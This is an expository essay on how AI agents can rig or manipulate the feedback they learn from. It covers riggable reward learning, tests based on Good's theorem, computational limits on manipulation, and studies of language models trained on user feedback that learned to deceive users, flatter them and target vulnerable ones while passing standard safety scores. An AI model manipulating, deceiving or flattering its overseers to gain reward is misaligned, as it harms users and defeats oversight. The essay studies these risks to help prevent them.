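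Armstrong and colleagues' "unriggable" condition avoids this difficulty because it uses only averages. It requires the agent's expected reward function to be the same whatever the agent does next. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this expectation is then a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

A truthful answer about a settled wish leaves the average at 50:50, but the nudge moves it to 90:10. The condition therefore permits the question and rules out the nudge in both columns of the table.

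But it also permits some obvious manipulation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, the agent plays White and gets a reward of 1 if White wins. On tails, it plays Black and gets a reward of 1 if White does not win. Before the flip, the agent can invert its reward function without changing the side it plays.

| Coin | Agent plays | Reward if it does nothing | Reward if it inverts |
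|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | 1 if White wins | 1 if White does not win |
| Tails | Black | 1 if White does not win | 1 if White wins |

Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent inverts its reward, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Against an equal opponent, the agent might earn about 0.5 by playing properly and nearly 1 by inverting its reward and losing deliberately.

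The condition misses this because it averages over the coin's two outcomes. With the coin held fixed, inverting changes the reward function in every game, but the average stays the same. Similarly, if half of an assistant's users want short answers and half want long ones, an agent could swap the labels on the feedback buttons and learn the wrong preference for every user without changing the totals.

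### An innocent twin for every unriggable process

A theorem by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that even a more sensitive test of the same kind could not catch the chess player. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one that matches it in the probability of every observation and in the average reward function after every history. An agent's expected score depends only on those two things, so the same policies are optimal under both processes.

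In the example of the child who asks a parent about a career, suppose the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". Before asking, the child expects an even mix of the banker reward function R_B and the doctor reward function R_D, which is (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent changes this to R_B, a shift of (1/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D. Hearing "doctor" produces the opposite shift. The construction starts with the even mix and adds the shifts for both parents' answers, including the answer of the parent the child never asks.

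| What the parents would say | Constructed reward function |
|---|---|
| Both banker | (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D |
| One banker, one doctor | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D |
| Both doctor | (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B |

The reward now depends only on facts about the parents, so the child can't influence it. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first two rows is R_B. The child therefore behaves as it did under the original rule.

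But nobody would have chosen these goals, which can reward the child for doing badly in a career. The child never acts on this incentive because it asks only one parent and so never learns that both agree.

In the original chess player example, the coin lands the same way whether or not the agent inverts its reward. No rule based on the coin alone can work, because heads would have to imply one reward function if the agent does nothing and the opposite one if it inverts. The construction therefore adds stranger environments, in which the agent's choice affects the coin. Let W be 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. The same steps then give the following rewards, with each row equally likely.

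| Coin if the agent does nothing | Coin if the agent inverts | Constructed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/2, whatever happens |
| Heads | Tails | 2W − 1/2 |
| Tails | Heads | 3/2 − 2W |
| Tails | Tails | 1/2, whatever happens |

If the agent inverts and sees heads, it could be in the first or third row. The rewards in those rows average 1 − W, so it plays White and tries to lose. On this account, the agent is pursuing a goal that it never had any control over.

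The account is absurd, since inverting a reward function should have no effect on a coin. But records of actual games can't establish that causal fact, because each coin lands only once and after only one of the two choices. The theorem therefore shows that observed probabilities and average rewards are not enough to identify influence, but it does not show that unriggable processes are harmless. Anyone who judged an agent safe because it behaved exactly like some uninfluenceable learner would also have to judge the chess player safe.

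### Refusing free information

Another approach is to look for behaviour that makes no sense for an agent with a fixed goal. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had given an early version of the argument in 1931.

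Suppose an observation will show which of several possibilities p is true, and U(a) is the utility of an act a. Good's theorem states that

Σ_p P(p) × max_a E[U(a) | p] ≥ max_a E[U(a)]

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act given what the agent sees. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act now. Looking first can't be worse on average, because the agent could always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway.

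For example, suppose the overseer already wants one of the two jobs, each equally likely, and the agent earns nothing for doing the wrong one. If the agent doesn't ask, it does best by choosing the easy job, which earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If it can ask without losing any reward, it earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 on average.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out the conditions for the theorem:

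- The information costs nothing, including time and lost opportunities.
- Getting it does not affect anything that determines how well the agent's options turn out, although it may change the agent's beliefs.
- The agent maximizes expected utility.
- The agent updates its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule.

The second condition is the useful one here because it fails when the overseer's answer sets the agent's goal instead of revealing it. Asking then affects how well the options turn out, and the agent may prefer not to know. This is why the gridworld agent that expected both parents to say "doctor" avoided them. An agent with a fixed goal might skip a question whose answer would not change its choice, but it should never give up reward to avoid an answer. A developer who sees an agent do this has good reason to check how it learns its goal.

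Refusal is still only a warning sign, because any of the theorem's conditions could have failed. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the conventional view that in apparent exceptions to the theorem, learning isn't really free. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, under plausible theories of how such agents should decide. A cautious agent that considers a set of probability distributions might therefore refuse free information without intending to manipulate its overseer.

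Ahmed and Salow also give a case in which the evidence is imprecise. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, the viewer can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side, so if it points at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. The viewer can buy a bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, which pays a dollar if it wins. Before the glance, each bet has an even chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. After the glance, two of the three remaining positions always have the wrong parity, so the viewer becomes 67 percent confident in the losing bet and buys it. Someone who knows this beforehand should refuse to look.

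Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of the evidence is controversial. It requires that the viewer not know exactly what evidence the glance provided, since a viewer who knew could work out the position from the range. Uncertain evidence alone doesn't cause the problem. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents that update on uncertain evidence using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule.

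The test also misses manipulators. The chess player is happy to see the coin, and an agent that has just nudged its overseer towards the easy job would likewise welcome being told, for free, which job the overseer now wants, because it could then choose that job.

### One reward function for everything

Nor can a developer settle the matter by inspecting what the agent ends up maximizing. An agent with a learning process ρ effectively maximizes a single combined reward, which averages the possible reward functions after each complete history h:

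R^ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from R^ρ whether the process is riggable. For the overseer, the combined reward is four numbers.

| History | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| No spending, "easy" | 10 |
| No spending, "hard" | 1 |
| Spending, "easy" | 9 |
| Spending, "hard" | 0 |

These numbers could equally describe an agent that learns its goal from the overseer and can rig the result, or the haulage firm that reinforces its bridge, whose objective is fixed and so cannot be rigged. Both will spend to influence the outcome, and the combined reward and the behaviour it produces cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore assess the learning process itself.

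The same ambiguity weakens the test based on Good's theorem. If an agent refuses to ask a question because the answer would give it a less convenient goal, a critic can say that asking changes the goal. A defender can reply that the agent has one fixed reward function over histories, which assigns less reward when it asks. On that view the theorem does not apply, because it assumes that asking does not itself lower the reward. Both descriptions predict the refusal, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the overseer's answer was meant to define success or was just another event in the world.

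### The same numbers with another story

Adding people's preferences to the model's state does not settle this either, because someone still has to choose which version of a person judges each action. Carroll and colleagues point out that using the version from just before the action gives the same real-time objective that led to Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist.

They also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem once a designer has chosen a function U that scores whole histories. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U. This construction is convenient, but it works for every possible U, including one under which the agent converts Bob and one under which it leaves him alone, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

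Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that it may be impossible to infer the right choice from the model's structure. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, in which case she stays tired, or becomes tired again if she had been energetic.

| | Tired Diana's reward | Energetic Diana's reward |
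|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Nudge her to exercise | −100 | 100 |

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change Diana just as they change him. Many people would side with Bob before he has seen conspiracy theories, but with Diana after she has exercised. If both judgements are right, no formula that uses only the numbers and the transition probabilities can be right in both cases, because it must give the same answer for both. Some people would side with tired Diana and call the nudge paternalistic, but they would need a reason that isn't in the table.

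A natural objection is that the model is incomplete. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is good for people, so a better model would include truth and health, and Bob and Diana would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, but reply that it would be very hard to include everything relevant and to elicit it from people. Someone would also have to decide that truth and health are the things to add, so the mathematics alone would still not separate learning from influence.

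### What a formal test needs to know

A test needs two pieces of causal information. The first is which variable defines success and which are only facts about the world, because this distinguishes the overseer from the bridge. The second is how the variable that defines success would have turned out, in the same case, if the agent had acted differently.

In a simulation, a developer can get the second by running the same case twice with the same random numbers. Running the chess game twice with the same coin would show the developer the inversion, even though every average looks fine. The same test would work on simulated users, but the result would be only as good as the simulation. For real people, the developer has to rely on assumptions, which may give only a range. For example, if the nudge raises the probability of "easy" from 0.5 to 0.9, it must change the wishes of at least 40 percent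 of overseers and could change those of up to 60 percent.

Even complete causal information would leave some cases undecided. Suppose one agent truthfully warns its overseers that the hard job will take three years, while another lies and says it will take ten. Both could change the same people's minds and have identical entries in every table above. To distinguish them, someone has to decide that the test should include whether what the agent said was true.

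## Does computational difficulty limit manipulation?

Even if no formal test can reliably catch an agent that influences its overseers, a designer might hope that the agent will fail to work out how to influence them. Choosing the best way to influence people is an optimization problem, and some optimization problems have no known algorithm that solves large cases in a reasonable time.

The idea that computational difficulty might limit manipulation first arose in the study of voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that, with three or more candidates, nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that a successful lie might be so hard to compute that voters may as well tell the truth, as Walsh (2010) recounts in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* Researchers have since proved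 that many voting rules are hard to manipulate in this sense, including the single transferable vote, which Australia uses to elect its House of Representatives.

### NP, PPAD and PLS

Computer scientists sort hard problems into classes. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one might take a very long time. PPAD contains problems of finding something, such as a Nash equilibrium, that a certain kind of theorem guarantees to exist. PLS contains problems of finding a solution that no single small change would improve.

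A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe the complete problems in these classes have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

### Satisfying every overseer at once

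Nohadani and Sharma proved that robust linear problems with decision-dependent uncertainty sets are NP-complete. The following example illustrates their proof. An agent can send or withhold each of several messages, and each overseer is sure to accept an hour of downtime if the agent meets at least one of three conditions. Ann, for example, is sure to accept if the agent sends message 1, sends message 2, or withholds message 3. Other overseers have different conditions, and some of them conflict.

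Asking whether any choice of messages satisfies everyone is an instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Nohadani and Sharma write it as an uncertainty set. Let x_1 be 1 if the agent sends message 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and so on, with values in between also allowed. Ann's tolerance ξ can then be anything that satisfies

ξ ≥ x_1, ξ ≥ x_2, ξ ≥ 1 − x_3, ξ ≤ 1

The agent wants to maximize the total tolerance guaranteed in the worst case. The lowest tolerance Ann could have is the highest of her three lower limits, which is 1 hour only if the agent fully meets one of her conditions. Setting every x to 0.5 guarantees only half an hour from each overseer. With m overseers, the guaranteed total therefore reaches m hours exactly when some choice of messages satisfies all of them. An algorithm that solved every problem of this kind quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

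With 50 messages, the agent has about 10¹⁵ combinations to choose from. But if each overseer's conditions involve three different messages, only one of the eight ways of handling those messages fails to satisfy that overseer. An agent that flips a coin for each message can therefore expect to satisfy seven eighths of the overseers. With 100 overseers, it gets an average of 87.5 hours of downtime without any computation, but it may be unable to work out whether any combination would give it all 100 hours.

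Real cases can also be easier than the theorem suggests. As with ambiguity sets, duality introduces new variables, and the problem is non-convex because it contains products of these variables and the decisions. But if a decision is yes-or-no, each product is either zero or the new variable itself, and linear constraints can express it if the planner has an upper bound M on the variable. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers accept.

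This "Big-M" method makes it harder for solvers to discard options, because the constraints with M loosen the bounds on how good those options could be. For yes-or-no decisions that lower the upper limits, Nohadani and Sharma offer a more efficient method that needs fewer constraints. They offer no such method for decisions that can take any value in a range.

### Why a stable point can be hard to find

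Hardness also affects learners that don't try to influence anyone. Retraining converges to a stable point when the ratio εβ/γ, usually called ρ, is below 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether another method could find a stable point when people respond too strongly to meet this condition.

The problem is provably PPAD-complete almost as soon as ρ passes 1. A model is stable to within τ if, judging by the slope of its loss, switching to any other allowed model would gain at most τ. Hard cases exist with ρ no higher than 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.007 when τ is 0.0001. In these cases, the loss is just a squared distance and people's response is affine (a linear function plus a constant).

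The proof encodes a *variational inequality*, which can be pictured as a marble in a box. At each position x, a force −F(x) pushes the marble. It can rest at x* if the force there is zero or pushes it against a wall:

F(x*) · (x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in the box

Finding a Nash equilibrium can take this form. The marble problem becomes a prediction problem if people respond to model x by producing the data point x − F(x), and the loss is half the squared distance between the model and the data. Retraining moves the model to the data point, or as near to it as the walls allow, so the model moves the way the force pushes the marble and stops only where the marble could rest. A fast way to find stable models would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly.

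Weakening the force by the same factor everywhere doesn't move the resting places, but it brings ρ closer to 1. A weak force also makes many positions look nearly stable, so the learner needs a smaller τ to find a real resting place. This is why the hard region starts closer to 1 as the permitted error shrinks.

Limits on the parameters also make an affine problem harder. Without them it would only be a set of linear equations, but each parameter can end up at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations for 20 parameters.

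Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a learner can find out about people's responses only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining would produce next, then any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of these steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This bound allows for more irregular responses than affine ones. If the response is affine and the learner sees the data exactly, trying one more model than there are parameters reveals the response completely, although the stable point may still be hard to compute.

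Close to the threshold, better methods than retraining exist.

| Value of ρ | Finding a model that is stable to within τ |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, but slows down as ρ approaches 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Retraining can cycle, but an ellipsoid method takes time polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/τ) |
| Up to 1 plus a multiple of τ⁴ | The ellipsoid method still works |
| Up to 1 plus a small multiple of τ | A 2025 method by Diakonikolas takes time polynomial in 1/τ |
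| Up to 1 + τ/0.0147 | PPAD-complete |

Retraining may need about 690 rounds to get a thousand times closer to the stable point if ρ is 0.99, and about 69,000 if ρ is 0.9999. If ρ is exactly 1, retraining can fail to converge. For example, if people respond to every model x with the data point −x, retraining alternates between x and −x forever, even though 0 is stable. The ellipsoid method avoids this by repeatedly cutting away part of the region that could contain a stable point.

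### Improving one decision at a time

PLS-hardness appears in *strategic classification*, in which an institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, who then change the features the rule uses if acceptance is worth the effort or money. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the institution's best rule is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is PLS-hard even to find a rule that the institution can't improve by changing its decision about any single type of applicant.

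The proof starts from a network with weighted links. The task is to divide its points into two groups so that moving any one point would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Each point represents a type of unqualified applicant, and each link represents a type of qualified applicant who can imitate the unqualified type at either end. The institution can't safely accept a qualified type directly, because a larger unqualified group would imitate it. It can only let the qualified applicants in by accepting one of the types they can imitate. With suitable weights, the institution gains from a link only if it accepts exactly one of the two types at its ends, so a rule that can't be improved gives a division of the network that can't be improved.

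PLS-hardness means that an institution that changes one decision at a time, and keeps only changes that help, may need an enormous number of changes before no single change helps. It still improves with each change it keeps. An agent looking for ways to influence its overseer could likewise gain influence throughout its search, even if the search takes very long to finish.

### When the best influence is easy to find

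The anticipating optimum is much easier to find if the performative risk is convex. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that it is convex if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, ρ is at most 1/2, and the response satisfies a condition called *mixture dominance*. Two models can be combined by blending their parameters into a single model or by using each on part of the population. Mixture dominance requires any fixed model's expected loss to be no higher on the data from the blend than on the data from the split.

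The limit of 1/2 is sharp. Suppose that people respond to a model θ with the data point εθ, and that the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the data point. Here ρ equals ε, and the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (1/2 − ε) × θ²

If ε is 0.4, the risk is 0.1θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. If ε is 0.6, the risk is −0.1θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so 0 is the worst model available. Retraining converges to 0 in both cases.

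Strong influence doesn't always make the problem hard. Miller and colleagues describe a forecast of an election's winning margin, where predicting a landslide keeps some voters at home. If the effect on the margin is linear in the model's parameters, the performative risk is convex under squared or absolute error, no matter how strong the effect is.

When people's response shifts the data in proportion to the parameters, the learner can use a two-stage method. It first deploys randomly chosen models, records how people react and fits a linear model of the reaction. It then uses the fitted model to calculate the best decision without further experiments. With d parameters, and under further conditions on the loss and the data, the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the lowest risk is proportional to d/Δ. General methods that search step by step for lower risk need about d²/Δ². For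 100 parameters and a Δ of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 samples against 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a simulation of loan applicants who adapt to a bank's model, the two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, while the general method had not fully converged after a million.

An agent can improve its policy without a model of how people react. The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* makes small random changes to a policy in opposite directions, measures the total reward each version earns after the environment responds, and uses the differences to estimate which changes would increase the reward. Getting within τ of the best policy takes on the order of τ⁻⁴ × log(1/τ) evaluations, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy requires more than 10,000 times as many evaluations.

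The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that the agent visit every state often enough, and that the objective include a bonus for acting randomly that is large enough to outweigh the environment's response. If the bonus is too small, the algorithm still finds a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, but that policy may be worse than the best one by an amount that depends on how strongly the environment responds.

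An agent using either method would in effect be experimenting on its overseer. The two-stage method produces an explicit model of the agent's influence, which a developer could inspect. The policy algorithm only compares total rewards, so an agent trained this way could learn to influence its overseer without representing the overseer as someone it can influence.

### Stability by mixing models

A designer who prefers stability can avoid the PPAD result by using several models and choosing among them at random. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo show that ordinary online learning finds such mixtures.

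An online algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. For some algorithms, the average regret per round approaches zero no matter what data arrive. If such an algorithm deploys T models, picking one of them at random with equal probability is stable to within regret/T. This result requires no assumption about how people respond.

For example, the outcome for one forecaster was 1 whenever its forecast was at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so retraining made it alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it instead starts at 0 and then forecasts the average of all past outcomes, its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. They approach 1/2, which is also the anticipating optimum.

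The mixture's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses, and roughly in proportion to 1/T for strongly convex losses, squared loss and log loss. Reaching a small error can still take many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

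Their newer method deploys a model, measures the slope of its loss on the resulting data and uses it to rule out some of the remaining models. After enough cuts, it forms a mixture of the models it has tried by calculating how often to use each. For any convex loss with bounded slopes, this takes about d × log(1/τ) deployments and d/τ² samples, ignoring smaller factors. With 10 parameters and a τ of 0.001, that is on the order of 70 deployments, compared with the million suggested by the 1/√T rate. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, the designer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

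The mixtures don't contradict the PPAD result, because being stable on average is a weaker requirement. Their stability also depends on the loss being convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture is unstable by at least 1/4. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not extend to training a language model.

Farina and Perdomo note that every known method for finding anticipating optima still requires strong assumptions about how people respond. This is somewhat reassuring for designers worried about deliberate manipulation, because a system can be stable on average even in cases where nobody knows how to calculate the best way to influence people. But a stable mixture can still influence people as a side effect, and an agent can do harm without finding the best way to influence them.

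### What an agent has to find

Proofs of NP-hardness concern the worst cases, and typical cases may be easy. Walsh generated many millions of elections, some from random votes and some from real voting records, and had a computer look for a successful manipulation in each one. In almost every election, it was easy either to find a manipulation or to prove that none existed.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, find a similar gap for AI leaderboards. A developer can raise a model's rank by training it on some of the test datasets. Finding the cheapest set that puts the model first is NP-hard if the leaderboard ranks models by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others. But one leaderboard they study has only 24 tasks, so a computer can check all 16.8 million subsets. Fast approximate methods exist for larger cases.

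An agent may not need to search at all. The agent that nudged its overseer towards the easy job had only two options, worth 5.5 and 8.1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not find exploits such as rewriting its own reward function, since people can easily see how these would raise the reward.

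Computational hardness gives more protection against schemes whose parts work only together. On the two-link road to the hospital, for example, strengthening either link alone raised the cost. An agent faces a similar obstacle if its overseer changes their mind only after hearing the same false claim from two sources. But an agent with 30 possible nudges has only 435 pairs to try, so the protection is limited. It would be much stronger against a scheme that needed 15 nudges at once.

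These results suggest that influence is easy to find when the agent has few options, or many options whose effects simply add up. Thirty independent nudges allow about a billion combinations, but the agent can test each nudge separately and keep those that increase its reward. Influence is also easier to find when the overseer responds smoothly, because small changes in behaviour then produce small changes in reward that the agent can follow. An overseer who reacts only past some threshold gives the agent no such signal until it reaches that threshold.

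Repeated feedback may matter most, because it lets an agent detect whether a nudge works. If a nudge raises the chance of "easy" from 0.5 to 0.9, an agent that tries it on 20 overseers and leaves another 20 alone will typically see a difference about three times the standard error. If the nudge raises the chance only to 0.51, the agent needs about 45,000 overseers in each group to see the effect as clearly. A system with one overseer can't get that many, but a chatbot with millions of users could reach that number quickly.

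Designers can make manipulation take more work without making it computationally hard. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a leaderboard's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. For the median model among 4,507, the number was 13 if the leaderboard averaged the scores, 12 if it used majority votes between pairs of models, and 22 if it used mean win rate. A designer who combines feedback from many overseers could compare rules for combining it by counting how many overseers an agent would have to sway under each rule. A faster algorithm would help the agent choose which overseers to approach, but would not reduce the number it has to sway.

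## Do trained systems exploit influence over their feedback?

Trained systems have often exploited their feedback. In experiments and commercial products, they have learned to mislead simulated users, flatter real ones and keep their failures out of the training data. There is much less evidence of a system learning to change what people want because the change earns it more reward.

Suppose an overseer wants the hard job done. An agent could persuade the overseer to want the easy job instead, which *changes the evaluator*. It could do the easy job and report that it did the hard one, which *deceives the evaluator*. Or it could add charts to its report because it has learned that this overseer approves any report with enough of them, which *exploits a flaw in a fixed reward* without changing what the overseer wants or saying anything false. The remedies differ, so it matters which of these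 occurred in an experiment.

### An incentive that short-sighted training hid

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues regard the second method as cheating and ask which kinds of training would lead a system to discover it.

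Two tests were designed to be simple enough that any learner able to detect the incentive should act on it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it later.

In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

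| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 but reduces its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore defect every time. The test's designers want this behaviour because such an agent has no incentive to change its environment to get more reward later.

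Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. No single learner planned ahead, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when selection took place, so their behaviour spread. Carroll and colleagues made a similar point about YouTube, that a system that optimizes one recommendation at a time can still end up with a far-sighted policy.

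Selection had this effect even when it happened after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and is already collecting the benefit. Q-learning, a standard method, made a related mistake without any selection when it was set to count only immediate rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in whatever kind of article the site put at the top, and readers who disliked that kind visited less often, so the audience was certain to change somewhat. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically ended up with only one type of reader. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training increased these shifts only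 among those that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

This is a case of changing the evaluator, because the feedback came from the readers' clicks, although the readers were simulated with only a few equations. To prevent this, the researchers tried *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's changes benefit another. It brought behaviour close to normal in most cases in the two small tests, but it did not work on the simulated news site.

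### Language models with simulated users

A language model can also affect its feedback through what it tells people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated its users and rated its answers. Training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

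The last column below applies the distinction between changing, deceiving and exploiting, which is not one that Williams and colleagues draw.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned | Effect on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip | Deceives the user, or changes what the user wants |
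| Advice about a risky action | The user trying the action and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers | Changes what the user does |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire the user already had | To encourage it | Exploits a flaw in a fixed reward |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views | Exploits a flaw in a fixed reward |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too, so it was not limited to one small model.

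The advice setting most resembles the example of the agent that nudged its overseer towards the easy job. Users were undecided about choices such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could raise its ratings by influencing their decision. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

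The assumption that everyone in a therapy-style conversation would reward harmful encouragement is also unrealistic, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only a small share of users who would. Even when the share was 2 percent, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the result also held without such hints. An agent can therefore learn to use a method that works on only a few people, as long as something in the conversation indicates who they are.

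This behavior can easily go unnoticed in average scores. After training in which 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A developer would have had to look at conversations with the vulnerable users to find it.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at 75 percent of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but they did improve scores on the standard tests. A developer looking at those scores would have thought the model was safer while it still treated vulnerable users badly.

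The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned a subtler tactic, changing what users wanted. It discouraged them from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

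When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason before it answered, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people, and they caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### How much simulated users can show

These users were other language models, instructed about what to reward. Training can fit a model to quirks in their behavior that no person shares. Williams and colleagues respond that the 2 percent result depends only on a few real people giving feedback of this kind. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Running the therapy-style experiment with real people would mean repeatedly releasing a model that the researchers expected to harm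 them.

The simulations also provide little evidence about lasting changes in preferences. The therapy-style and political conversations contained only one exchange, the other two settings had two, and no user returned later with different preferences. The experiments provide good evidence that training on feedback can produce deception and flattery, and some evidence that it can teach a model to influence a decision. They do not test whether a model would learn to turn someone like Bob into a conspiracy theorist because he would be easier to please afterwards.

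### Feedback from real users

Companies have trained deployed systems on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. About 0.1 percent of messages receive one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of a chatbot using the predictions together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and weighted the predictions differently for each version.

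| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in real Love reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and when the reactions were weighted too heavily, it ended messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness scores fell further as that weight increased, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both new versions.

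The reward model had learned from past reactions, and nothing users did during training could change its scores. Training therefore could not reward the chatbot for changing its users, and the affectionate farewells exploited a flaw in a fixed reward. People often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, so a warm ending was an easy way to get a high score. The method achieved its aim of getting more reactions from real users, but this does not show whether those users were better served.

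In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

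Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update within days. In an earlier statement, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

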